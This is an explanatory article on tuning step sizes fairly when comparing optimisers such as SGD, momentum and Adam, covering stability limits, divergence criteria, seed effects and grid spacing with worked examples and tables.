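# Fair hyperparameter tuning when comparing neural-network optimisers

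## What is compared, and one tuning protocol from start to finish

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often many millions of numbers, until the loss is small. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on example data. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights. The oldest one in wide use is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually run with an addition called momentum. The best-known alternative is Adam, introduced in 2014. Researchers keep proposing new optimisers, and their papers nearly always include experiments comparing the new optimiser with SGD and Adam.

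Every optimiser has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, or step size, which scales every change to the weights. A good optimiser looks slow if its learning rate is far too small, and training diverges if it is too large. Comparing two optimisers therefore requires tuning each one first, by running it with several settings and keeping the best. The tuning protocol specifies which hyperparameters may vary and over what values (the search space), how many training runs (trials) each optimiser gets, how many times to repeat a run, and which score is used to choose the best settings.

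The optimiser that performs best on a given network and dataset can depend on the tuning protocol. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the search space may be the single most important factor behind the rankings in the recent literature, and contradicted some of those rankings by changing the search space.

### Stochastic gradients

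Write θ for the list of all the network's weights and xᵢ for one of M training examples. The training loss is the average of the losses on the single examples:

L(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight against its slope lowers the loss, as long as the move is short enough.

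Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all M examples for every single step. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and training takes thousands of steps. So the optimiser works with an estimate. It draws a small random subset B of the examples, called a mini-batch, and averages the gradients over that subset only:

g(θ) = (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ), summing over the examples i in B

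The stochastic gradient is the gradient of the loss averaged over a random mini-batch of training examples. On CIFAR-10, computing it with a mini-batch of 128 images takes about 390 times less computation than computing the exact gradient. Averaged over many random draws, it equals the exact gradient, but any one draw has a random error. The variance of this error is inversely proportional to the mini-batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error.

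The noise can be large enough to hide the direction in which a weight should move. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation three times the true slope, the stochastic gradient has the correct sign only about 63 per cent of the time. Optimisers differ mainly in how they handle this noise and the very different sizes of slopes across the network.

### The update rules of SGD, momentum and Adam

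In the rules below, t is the step number, gₜ is the stochastic gradient at step t, and α is the step size. All operations apply to each weight separately.

SGD moves each weight against its stochastic gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α gₜ

SGD with momentum keeps a running sum uₜ of past gradients, which starts at zero, and moves along that sum:

uₜ = β uₜ₋₁ + gₜ
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α uₜ

The momentum constant β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old gradients fade. At the common value of 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, while gradients that keep pointing the same way add up. Setting β to zero gives plain SGD.

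Adam keeps two running averages. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it by these steps:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ
vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²
m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

mₜ averages the gradients and vₜ averages their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how far back each average reaches. Both averages start at zero and would be too small in the first steps, so the third and fourth lines correct them. βᵗ means β to the power t. The small constant ε keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero when v̂ₜ is very small. Kingma and Ba recommended α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which became the defaults.

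On the first step, the division cancels the size of the gradient. After one gradient g, m₁ is 0.1g, and the correction turns it back into g. Likewise, v₁ is 0.001g² and becomes g². Ignoring ε, the weight then moves by α times g/|g|, which is α in one direction or the other.

### Why each optimiser needs its own step size

The same α produces a different step size in each rule. Suppose a weight's gradient stays at 0.01 for many steps and α is 0.1. SGD moves the weight by 0.001 per step. With momentum at 0.9, the running sum builds up to ten times the gradient, so the weight moves by 0.01. Adam divides the gradient by the square root of its running average square, 0.0001, which gives 1, so the weight moves by 0.1. For all three to move the weight by 0.001 per step, α would have to be 0.1 for SGD, 0.01 for momentum and 0.001 for Adam.

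Even that conversion holds only for this gradient. If the loss is multiplied by 100, the gradient becomes 1, and SGD and momentum move 100 times as far, while Adam's step does not change. Kingma and Ba saw this invariance as an advantage. Adam's steps are roughly bounded by α whatever the scale of the gradients, which they thought made it relatively easy to know the right order of magnitude for α in advance. They still searched a dense grid of hyperparameters for the competing methods in their own comparisons and reported the best setting.

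A name such as "Adam" does not fully identify what is being compared. Choi and colleagues define an optimiser as an update rule together with the hyperparameters left free for tuning. By this definition, momentum with a free β and momentum with β fixed at 0.9 are different optimisers, because someone tuning the first has more settings to choose from. Adam with ε tuned and Adam with ε at its default are also different optimisers. In the protocol below, every method has exactly one free setting.

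### The training, validation and test sets, and the seed

A network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss does not guarantee that it will do well on new data. Researchers therefore split their data into training and test sets. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the simple trick that machine learning depends on.

If a researcher tunes an optimiser by trying ten step sizes and keeping the one that scores highest on some set of data, part of its lead may be luck. Researchers usually address this by using three sets of data. The optimiser computes gradients on the training set, the researcher compares hyperparameters on the validation set, and the test set is used only at the end, to score the finished network. Choi and colleagues say that most practitioners tune on a validation set, usually adjusting some of the hyperparameters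 and leaving the rest at fixed defaults.

Training itself also involves chance. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, and researchers often crop and mirror images at random too. A random-number generator produces all these choices from one starting number, the seed. Two runs with identical hyperparameters but different seeds therefore end with somewhat different accuracies. Repeating a run with a new seed, called a replication, shows how large these differences are. A gap between two optimisers means little until researchers compare it with the differences between seeds.

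### What Balles and Hennig set out to explain

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2017) compared SGD, SGD with momentum and several adaptive methods, including Adam, giving each the same amount of tuning. The adaptive methods did worse on held-out data. The result drew attention, and Lukas Balles and Philipp Hennig, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, wanted to know which ingredient of Adam was responsible. The first version of their work was *Follow the Signs for Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2017). They rewrote it, with new experiments, as *Dissecting Adam* (2018) for the International Conference on Machine Learning. This section follows the tuning protocol in *Dissecting Adam*.

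Their starting point is a piece of algebra. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in one component of the stochastic gradient. The average of the squared gradient is then ∇L² + σ², which is what Adam's v̂ₜ estimates, while m̂ₜ estimates ∇L. Adam's direction is therefore approximately

∇L / √(∇L² + σ²) = sign(∇L) · 1 / √(1 + σ²/∇L²)

The first factor on the right-hand side is the sign of the slope, which keeps the slope's direction and discards its size. The second is a damping factor that shortens the step when the noise is large relative to the slope. It is 1 when there is no noise, and 1/√10, or about 0.32, when the noise has a standard deviation three times the slope.

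An optimiser can have both factors, either one alone, or neither, so Balles and Hennig compared four methods. In all of them, m is a running average of the gradients.

- M-SGD, their form of SGD with momentum, moves each weight by αm. It uses neither the sign nor the damping.
- M-SSD, stochastic sign descent with momentum, moves each weight by α in the direction of the sign of m. There is no damping.
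- Adam, in its standard form, combines the sign with the damping.
- M-SVAG, the new method, moves each weight by αγm, where γ is a damping factor. It keeps the size of the gradient and adds damping.

M-SVAG damps its gradient estimate by the factor that brings it closest to the true slope in mean squared error. For an estimate with mean p and variance s, that factor is p²/(p² + s). With an averaging constant of 0.9, the variance of a running average settles at 0.1/1.9, or about a nineteenth, of a single gradient's variance. In the example with noise three times the slope, the best factor is therefore 0.1 for a single gradient and about 0.68 for the running average.

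The four methods fill a two-by-two table, so comparing M-SGD with M-SSD isolates the effect of the sign, and comparing M-SGD with M-SVAG isolates the effect of the damping. These comparisons depend heavily on tuning, because if one method had a badly chosen step size, its poor result would look like evidence about the sign or the damping.

### The four workloads

A workload is a fixed combination of network, data and loss on which researchers compare optimisers. Balles and Hennig used four. In two, they trained plain convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, one on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and the other on CIFAR-10. In the third, they trained a wide residual network, a larger and deeper image model, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the fourth, they trained a recurrent network to predict each next character in Tolstoy's *War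 and Peace*.

### The search, step by step

Balles and Hennig carried out the same procedure separately for each method on each workload.

They first looked by trial and error for the largest step size at which training remained stable. From there they searched downwards over about two orders of magnitude, using 6, 3 and 1 times each power of ten (for example, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01).

During each run they measured accuracy at regular intervals on the full test set and on a portion of the training set. The score of a step size was the highest test accuracy measured during its run. For example, a run with test accuracies of 71, 78, 80 and then 79 per cent would score 80. For each method they kept the step size with the highest score, repeated its run ten times with different seeds, and reported the results of the repeats. The 2017 version used the same search but described no repeats.

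They published the step sizes they had tried. The lists for CIFAR-10 follow, with the winner in bold.

| Method | Step sizes tried on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| M-SGD | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06, **0.03**, 0.01, 0.006, 0.003 |
| Adam | 0.006, 0.003, 0.001, **0.0006**, 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00006 |
| M-SSD | 0.006, 0.003, 0.001, 0.0006, 0.0003, **0.0001**, 0.00006, 0.00003 |
| M-SVAG | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, **0.06**, 0.03, 0.01, 0.006 |

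On Fashion-MNIST the winner was 0.1 for M-SGD, out of ten values, and 0.001 for Adam, out of eight. The lists for *War and Peace* sit much higher for the two methods that use the size of the gradient:

| Method | Step sizes tried on *War and Peace* |
|---|---|
| M-SGD | 10, 6, **3**, 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 |
| Adam | 0.01, 0.006, **0.003**, 0.001, 0.0006, 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00006 |
| M-SSD | 0.01, 0.006, 0.003, **0.001**, 0.0006, 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00006 |
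| M-SVAG | 30, **10**, 6, 3, 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The M-SGD step sizes look large partly because M-SGD uses a running average of gradients, while ordinary momentum uses a running sum. With a momentum constant of 0.9, the sum is ten times the average, so an M-SGD step size of 0.03 corresponds to about 0.003 with ordinary momentum.

These lists confirm on real networks what the one-weight example suggested. M-SGD's best step size was 100 times Adam's on Fashion-MNIST, 50 times on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times on *War and Peace*, so no single conversion factor would have worked for all three. Multiplying Adam's best step size by 100 would have given the best value for M-SGD on Fashion-MNIST, but a value ten times too low on *War and Peace*.

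The lists also give some support to Kingma and Ba's claim that the scale of Adam's step size is easy to guess. Across these three workloads, Adam's winning step sizes run from 0.0006 to 0.003, a factor of five, and the default of 0.001 wins on Fashion-MNIST. M-SGD's winning step sizes run from 0.03 to 3, a factor of 100. Three workloads are few, but the difference is large. Skipping the tuning would have hurt M-SGD more, because any single step size would have been far from the best on at least one workload, whereas Adam's default would have been close to the best step size on all three.

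### How many trials each method received

Each value in a list stands for one step size tried, so the lists give the tuning budget directly.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | *War and Peace* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-SGD | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| Adam | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 |
| M-SSD | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| M-SVAG | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |

The budgets are similar but not equal. The widest gap is on Fashion-MNIST, where M-SGD and M-SVAG had ten values each and M-SSD had seven. The budgets differ partly because some lists extend further down than others. The largest value in Adam's list on CIFAR-10 is 100 times the smallest, and in M-SVAG's list on *War and Peace* it is 300 times the smallest.

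Balles and Hennig used more runs to measure their chosen settings than to choose them. They tried 98 step sizes across the three workloads, then ran each workload's four winning settings ten times each, for 120 more runs.

### What stayed fixed

Balles and Hennig varied only the step size. They set the momentum constant to 0.9 for M-SGD, M-SSD and M-SVAG, and left Adam's other constants at their defaults (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸). In the terms of Choi and colleagues, Balles and Hennig compared four optimisers with one free hyperparameter each.

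They also set the step-size schedule in advance. A schedule is a plan for changing the step size during training, typically by lowering it towards the end. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 the step size stayed constant. On CIFAR-100 and *War and Peace* it decreased on the same schedule for all four methods, so the initial step size was the only part of the schedule they tuned. They also fixed the number of training steps for each workload.

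Balles and Hennig picked the step size that gave the highest test accuracy within a fixed number of training steps, which they considered close to how a practitioner would use the methods. Their view is plausible, because a practitioner with limited computing time will often leave the secondary constants alone, try a handful of step sizes and keep whichever network predicts best. Reaching the lowest possible training loss matters little for that purpose. A theorist studying optimisation might have tuned for training loss instead, and could have ended up with other step sizes.

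### What the experiments concluded

Balles and Hennig concluded that the sign accounted for most of the difference between Adam and momentum, because the methods mostly fell into two groups, with Adam behaving like M-SSD and M-SGD behaving like M-SVAG. Whether taking the sign helped or hurt depended on the workload. Damping helped more consistently, and the damped methods did at least as well as their undamped counterparts.

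The remaining conclusion concerned performance on new data, the puzzle they had started from. On CIFAR-100, Adam reached a lower training loss than M-SGD but a worse test accuracy. M-SSD showed the same pattern, but M-SVAG did not. Balles and Hennig concluded that the sign is the problematic part of Adam and that practitioners could try M-SVAG where Adam fails.

The inference depends on how well the step sizes were tuned, because each conclusion rests on differences between tuned methods. It is also specific to the networks involved. In their 2017 experiments, Balles and Hennig searched step sizes in the same way on CIFAR-100, but with a smaller network and SGD without momentum. SGD had the lowest training loss of all the methods and the worst test accuracy, roughly the reverse of the later pattern. So the dataset and search procedure did not by themselves determine which kind of method would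 do better on new data.

Choi and colleagues later cited the 2017 version as part of the conventional wisdom that their experiments contradicted. They tuned Adam's other constants along with its step size and found that Adam never did worse than momentum or SGD on their workloads, which again included Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and *War and Peace*.

### Decisions open to question

Balles and Hennig described their protocol in enough detail for a reader to see where somebody else might have chosen differently:

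- They found the upper end of each list by trial and error, which requires a judgement about when a run counts as stable.
- They tried about three step sizes per power of ten and went down by roughly two powers of ten, for every method.
- They tuned the step size alone. Momentum, the schedules and Adam's remaining constants stayed where they had put them beforehand.
- The methods received between seven and ten trials on the workloads counted above, a small budget and a slightly unequal one.
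- The ten seeds came after the choice of step size, so the repeats measured the winner and had no part in picking it.
- The score that picked the winner was test accuracy, at the best moment of the run, and the same test set then supplied the reported results.

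## Finding the largest stable step size

The stability limit is the step size above which training diverges. For a loss with a single weight and constant curvature, a few lines of algebra give the limit exactly. In a real network the curvature changes during training, so researchers have to find the limit by running the optimiser. Balles and Hennig looked for it by trial and error.

### The limit for gradient descent and for momentum

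Suppose a network has one weight x and the loss L(x) = ½λx², a parabola with its lowest point at zero. The number λ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as x changes. The slope at x is λx, so gradient descent (SGD with the exact gradient) follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αλxₜ = (1 − αλ)xₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − αλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires α < 2/λ. Above that value, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. For λ = 10 the limit is 0.2:

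| Step size α | Factor per step | Course of a run that starts at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | The distance halves at every step |
| 0.1 | 0 | One step reaches the minimum |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | The weight swings from side to side and slowly settles |
| 0.201 | −1.01 | The distance is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | The distance is about 14,000 after 100 steps |

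The best step size here is half the limit. A run just above the limit can look healthy for a hundred steps.

With momentum, the update also contains the running sum of past gradients. Since α uₜ₋₁ equals xₜ₋₁ − xₜ, the sum drops out of the equations and leaves

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − αλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁

The solutions are combinations of powers rᵗ, where r solves r² − (1 + β − αλ)r + β = 0. The run is stable when both roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Their product is β, so if they are a complex pair, each has size √β and the run is stable. As α grows, the roots become real and one of them eventually reaches −1. Putting r = −1 into the equation gives 2 + 2β − αλ = 0, so the limit is

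α = 2(1 + β)/λ

For λ = 10 and β = 0.9, the largest stable step size is 0.38, nearly twice that of gradient descent. At α = 0.4, the roots are −1.5 and −0.6, so the oscillations grow by half at every step.

Momentum raises the limit because when a weight bounces across the minimum, its gradients alternate in sign and partly cancel. At the limit, the running sum is g(1 − β + β² − …) = g/(1 + β), about half of a single gradient g.

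For averaged momentum, the form used in M-SGD and Adam, the limit is 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)λ), which is 1/(1 − β) times the limit without averaging. In the example, it is 3.8, or 19 times the limit for gradient descent.

With many weights, the direction of greatest curvature limits the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with a bowl-shaped function that has curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Gradient descent converges at a step size of 0.09 and diverges at 0.11, although it would converge at any step size below 2 along the shallow direction alone.

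### Curvature rises during training

The same work measured the largest curvature of real networks during training with exact gradients. This curvature tended to rise for as long as training was stable. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. By the formula 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature, the largest stable step size would fall from about 0.32 to 0.0009 within one run.

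At ordinary step sizes, training crosses the theoretical limit partway through, but Cohen and colleagues found that it usually does not diverge. In a small network trained at a step size of 0.01, the curvature passed the limit of 2/0.01 = 200, and the weights began to swing more and more widely along the direction of greatest curvature. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then kept falling unevenly while the curvature hovered around 200. They named this regime the edge of stability. Training with momentum behaved the same way, with the curvature levelling off at (2 + 2β)/α. Training was slow at step sizes small enough to avoid the edge. In one example it took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger step size.

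The formula explains why the step size has a limit and why that limit differs between optimisers. The limit has to be found through training runs, because applying the formula to the curvature at one moment does not give the step size at which a run fails.

### Adam's rescaled curvature

Adam divides the step for each weight by √v̂, the root of the running average of squared gradients. If v̂ stays fixed, Adam on a single weight behaves like averaged momentum on a loss with curvature λ/√v̂. With β₁ = 0.9 the limit is

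α = 38√v̂/λ

If λ is 10 and √v̂ is 0.01, Adam's largest stable step size is 0.038. Multiplying the loss by 100 raises λ to 1,000 and √v̂ to 1, which leaves Adam's limit at 0.038 but cuts gradient descent's limit from 0.2 to 0.002.

Because v̂ changes during training, it was unclear whether this reasoning applied to Adam. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested it on several image networks in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, again with exact gradients. The largest rescaled curvature rose and then levelled off near 38/α, as the fixed-v̂ calculation predicts, but the raw curvature usually kept rising. Adam can enter steeper regions because larger gradients there raise v̂, which shortens its steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability, together with the higher threshold due to momentum, may be why Adam is so forgiving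 in practice.

Adam's largest stable step size depends on v̂, which differs from weight to weight and changes over the run, so no fixed factor converts SGD's limit into Adam's.

### Measurements of the limit at different momentum constants

In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) study a valley-shaped loss surface with steep walls and a gently sloping floor, along which training makes useful progress. They prove that if the valley is flat and bends slowly, averaged momentum raises the largest stable step size by a factor of roughly (1 + β)/(1 − β), the same as on the parabola.

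They then measured the limit on a language model with about 20 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. For each momentum constant, they searched a grid for the largest step size at which the training loss did not diverge. The limit rose with momentum for both SGD and Adam, but much less than the theory predicts. These are the values on the curves they fitted to their measurements:

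| Optimiser | Limit without momentum | Limit at a momentum constant of 0.9 | Ratio | Ratio on the parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, averaged momentum | 0.67 | 3.05 | 4.6 | 19 |
| Adam | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 1.3 | 19 |

For Adam, the limit fell again as β₁ approached 1. Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the bends and curvature of the valley and, for SGD, also to gradient noise. The ratios are approximate because the fitted curves only summarise the measurements, but the gap is still far too large for anyone to compute an optimiser's limit from its momentum constant. In the units of ordinary momentum, the SGD limit falls from 0.67 to about 0.31, whereas it would nearly double on a parabola.

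A grid that stops at too small a step size can hide a difference between optimisers. In the same experiments, SGD with a step size of 0.1 reached a validation loss of 2.066 without momentum and 2.065 with a momentum constant of 0.9. At a step size of 1, SGD diverged without momentum but reached 1.781 with it. A researcher whose grid stopped at 0.1 would have concluded that momentum makes no difference.

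### The search as an algorithm

A researcher can find the limit of one optimiser on one workload as follows:

1. Fix everything else as it will be in the comparison, including the momentum constant, batch size, schedule and number of steps.
2. Start at a step size that ought to diverge. If the run survives, multiply the step size by a constant factor, such as 3, until a run fails.
3. When a run diverges, stop it, divide the step size by the factor and restart from the initial weights.
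4. Stop at the first step size whose run survives to the end, and repeat that run with other seeds. If any of them diverges, go down once more.

The result is below the true limit by at most the chosen factor, apart from the effects of chance. If the search starts at 3 with a factor of 3 and the true limit is 0.02, it restarts five times and ends at 0.012.

Failed runs often take few steps, although a run that diverges late takes far more. Ashmitha R and Frochte (2026), in *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking*, simulated such a search for Adam by replaying recorded runs on four workloads: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, Imagenette (a ten-class collection of larger photographs) and AG News (news items in four topics). The search started at a step size of 3, restarted four times and ended at 0.01 on every workload. The failed attempts together took less than 4 per cent of the steps of one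 full run.

### What counts as divergence

The result of the search depends on when a run counts as failed. The clearest sign of failure is a loss that the software reports as infinite or "not a number". That criterion alone is too lenient, especially for Adam. When SGD diverges, its oscillations grow exponentially and the loss soon overflows. Adam's updates stay roughly bounded by the step size α, so a run can be useless while its loss remains finite.

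Ashmitha R and Frochte also counted a run as diverged once its loss exceeded five times the starting value. This rule detects explosions earlier but still misses networks that learn nothing. A network that guesses among four equally common classes has a loss of about 1.4 under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Training starts at roughly that value, so the network could stay there without ever triggering the rule. This happened on AG News, where Adam counted as stable at a step size of 0.01 with an accuracy of 25 per cent, the same as guessing. At 0.001 it reached 90.2 per cent. If a stable run must also beat guessing, Adam's limit on that grid drops from 0.01 to 0.001.

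A rule that rejects any run whose loss rises above its starting value is too strict, because it can reject runs that spike and recover. A sensible compromise is to stop a run if its loss becomes infinite and otherwise judge it at the end, counting it as failed if the loss has not fallen clearly below its starting value. The same rule should apply to every optimiser, because a stricter rule for one lowers the upper end of its step-size range and may exclude its best step size.

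### Warm-up, clipping, batch size and run length

Warm-up means starting with a small step size and raising it over the first training steps. In tests by Ashmitha R and Frochte, Adam on CIFAR-10 diverged at a step size of 0.1 without warm-up but reached 80.9 per cent accuracy with 200 warm-up steps. On Fashion-MNIST, all five seeds diverged at 0.1 even with the same warm-up. Warm-up can therefore raise the largest stable step size by a factor of ten or more on one workload without preventing divergence at the same step size on another.

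Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a bound. It did not prevent Adam from diverging at a step size of 0.1 on any of the four workloads. Clipping scales the whole gradient by a single factor, but Adam's first step does not depend on the gradient's size, so clipping does not shorten that step. In plain SGD, clipping caps the length of every step at α times the bound and should raise the largest stable step size. Adding the same clipping to both optimisers is therefore not neutral.

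Smaller batches tend to lower the limit, because the curvature varies from batch to batch. Suppose all batches share the same minimum but have random curvatures with mean λ and standard deviation s. Each step multiplies the average squared distance from the minimum by 1 − 2αλ + α²(λ² + s²), which is below 1 only if

α < 2λ/(λ² + s²)

With λ = 10 and s = 10, the limit is 0.1, half the value for exact gradients. Quadrupling the batch size halves s to 5 and raises the limit to 0.16. Real networks are more complicated, but a limit found at one batch size is not reliable for another.

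The largest stable step size found in a short pilot run can be too high for the full run, because a longer run gives the curvature more time to rise and leaves more chances for an unlucky series of batches. The curvature can also rise very early. Ashmitha R and Frochte saw it rise substantially within the first five steps in a GPT-2-type language model.

### Near the limit, some seeds diverge

Whether a step size is stable can also depend on the random seed. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, trained a simple network with SGD at a series of step sizes, using ten seeds for each. Performance improved as the step size grew, up to a range they call the "danger zone", where some seeds trained well and others diverged. In their example, a slightly smaller step size would have performed just as well without the failures.

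Step sizes that diverge on only some seeds matter most when researchers tune with a single seed. A step size that diverges on 30 per cent of seeds has a 70 per cent chance of not diverging in its one tuning run, and may then be selected. With ten seeds, the chance that no run diverges is only about 3 per cent.

Schmidt and colleagues benchmarked fifteen optimisers, tuning each with one seed and then running the best setting on ten seeds. Of the 4,800 runs for each tuning budget, across all workloads and schedules, 18 diverged with the small budget, 24 with the medium and 17 with the large.

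| Optimiser | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Adagrad | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Adadelta | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| The other twelve, including Adam | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 18 | 24 | 17 |

No more than half a per cent of runs failed, but plain SGD accounted for 32 of the 59 failures. None occurred with a constant step size, and 31 occurred with a schedule that begins with a warm-up. Perhaps warm-up allowed the tuning run to use larger step sizes without failing, though Schmidt and colleagues caution that there are too few cases for firm conclusions.

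A few failed runs can still decide a particular comparison. With the medium budget and a gradually falling step size, SGD averaged 70.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 30.8 points, while SGD with momentum averaged 86.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2. If two of ten seeds stayed at chance accuracy and the other eight trained normally, the results would roughly match the SGD figures. The gap would then mostly reflect a step size chosen too close to the stability limit.

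### A cheap probe for Adam's limit

Ashmitha R and Frochte also propose a probe that estimates the limit without a series of failed runs. It uses Armijo backtracking, an old method for choosing step lengths. The probe tries a step of length 1 from the initial weights and checks whether the loss on one batch falls by a small required amount. If not, it halves the step and tries again.

On a parabola with curvature λ, the test accepts almost exactly the steps smaller than 2/λ. For λ = 10, it rejects 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and accepts 0.125, which is within a factor of two of the true limit of 0.2. When three image networks were trained, the accepted step shrank as the largest curvature grew, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.95 on a logarithmic scale. Part of this correlation arose because both quantities trended over the run. With the trend removed, the correlations were −0.60 to −0.70.

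For Adam, the probe searches along the direction of Adam's first step and caps the step size at twice the accepted length. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Adam diverged at every step size from 0.1 upwards. With the cap, no run diverged at requested step sizes up to 3, and average accuracy was between 81.7 and 83.9 per cent. The probe added about 1 per cent to the training time.

The probe is less precise than these results suggest. It returned the same cap, 0.0078 (2/256), for three quite different workloads: CIFAR-10, Imagenette and AG News. This is the value it returns after rejecting all eight steps it is allowed to try. On AG News the cap prevented divergence, but the network did no better than chance. On a simple fully connected network, 3 of 13 capped runs still diverged, depending on the order of the training batches. The probe gives a reasonable starting point for a search with Adam, but it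 cannot replace runs with several seeds.

### The limit and the best step size

The largest stable step size for each optimiser sets the upper end of its grid in the comparison. This is fairer than giving SGD and Adam the same range, which could lie entirely above Adam's limit or far below SGD's.

It does not supply the best step size. In the experiments of Ashmitha R and Frochte, Adam scored lower at the largest surviving step size than at a tenth of it on all four workloads:

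| Workload | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| Imagenette | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 90.2% |

The difference on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between seeds, but on AG News it is large enough to determine whether the network works at all.

The best step size is not a fixed fraction of the largest stable one either. In the lists of step sizes that Balles and Hennig published, the best value was between 1/60 and 1/3 of the largest value tried. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the largest value would have been the best step size for Adam but six times too large for M-SSD.

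## Laying out the grid of step sizes

The stability limit is the top of each optimiser's range, but the researcher still has to decide which smaller step sizes to try. Researchers usually choose a logarithmic grid, in which neighbouring step sizes differ by a roughly constant factor. That factor, the position of the grid and the units of the step size can each favour one optimiser over another.

### Factors rather than differences

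On a parabola with curvature λ, gradient descent with a step size α well below the stability limit takes about 1/(αλ) steps to shrink the distance from the minimum by a factor of 2.7. Halving α therefore doubles the training time, whether α goes from 0.02 to 0.01 or from 0.002 to 0.001. Subtracting 0.001 from α barely slows training when α is 0.02, but stops it when α is 0.001.

A grid of evenly spaced step sizes wastes most of its trials. Ten evenly spaced values from 0.01 to 1 start at 0.01, 0.12 and 0.23, so only one lies below 0.1, while the last two, 0.89 and 1, differ by just 12 per cent. If the best step size is 0.035, the closest values on either side, 0.01 and 0.12, are both off by a factor of more than three. Ten values over the same range, each 1.67 times the one before, would include 0.028 and 0.046.

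A logarithmic grid also works better when the scale of the best step size is unknown. Multiplying the loss by 100 divides SGD's best step size by 100. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the curve of final performance against step size by two powers of ten without changing its shape, so the same spacing still works.

### How far the best value can lie from the grid

If neighbouring grid points differ by a factor of r, a best step size that falls between them is at most a factor of √r from the nearer one. This worst case occurs when the best step size is at their geometric mean.

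| Grid | Factor between neighbours | Largest distance to the nearest point | Values needed to cover a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten | 10 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1 and 5 times each power of ten | 5 or 2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Half-powers of ten (1, 3.2, 10, …) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 1, 3 and 6 times each power of ten | 3, 2 or 1.7 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Doublings | 2 | 1.4 | 8 |

Uneven spacing makes a grid somewhat less accurate. The grid of ones and fives needs as many trials as the half-powers, but its nearest value can differ from the best step size by a factor of 2.2 instead of 1.8. The pattern of 1, 3 and 6, which Balles and Hennig used, has its widest gap between 1 and 3, so it can be off by a factor of 1.7. Three evenly spaced values per power of ten would reduce that to 1.5.

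These distances assume that the grid points on both sides of the best value are usable. If the best step size is 0.09 and training diverges above 0.095, the nearest points on a grid of powers of ten are 0.1, which makes training diverge, and 0.01, which is nine times too small. Starting the grid at the measured stability limit instead of a round number largely avoids this problem.

### How a coarse grid can reverse a close comparison

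Near the best step size α*, a reasonable first approximation is that the final loss is quadratic in the logarithm of α:

L(α) = L* + c (log₁₀ α − log₁₀ α*)²

L* is the loss at the best step size, and c measures how sensitive the optimiser is to a wrong step size. Suppose two optimisers both have c = 0.2. Optimiser A's lowest loss is 0.500, at a step size of 0.04, and optimiser B's is 0.520, at 0.001. A is therefore better by 0.020 when both use their best step size.

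| Grid | Value nearest to A's best | A's loss | B's loss | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten | 0.1 | 0.532 | 0.520 | B |
| Half-powers of ten | 0.032 | 0.502 | 0.520 | A |
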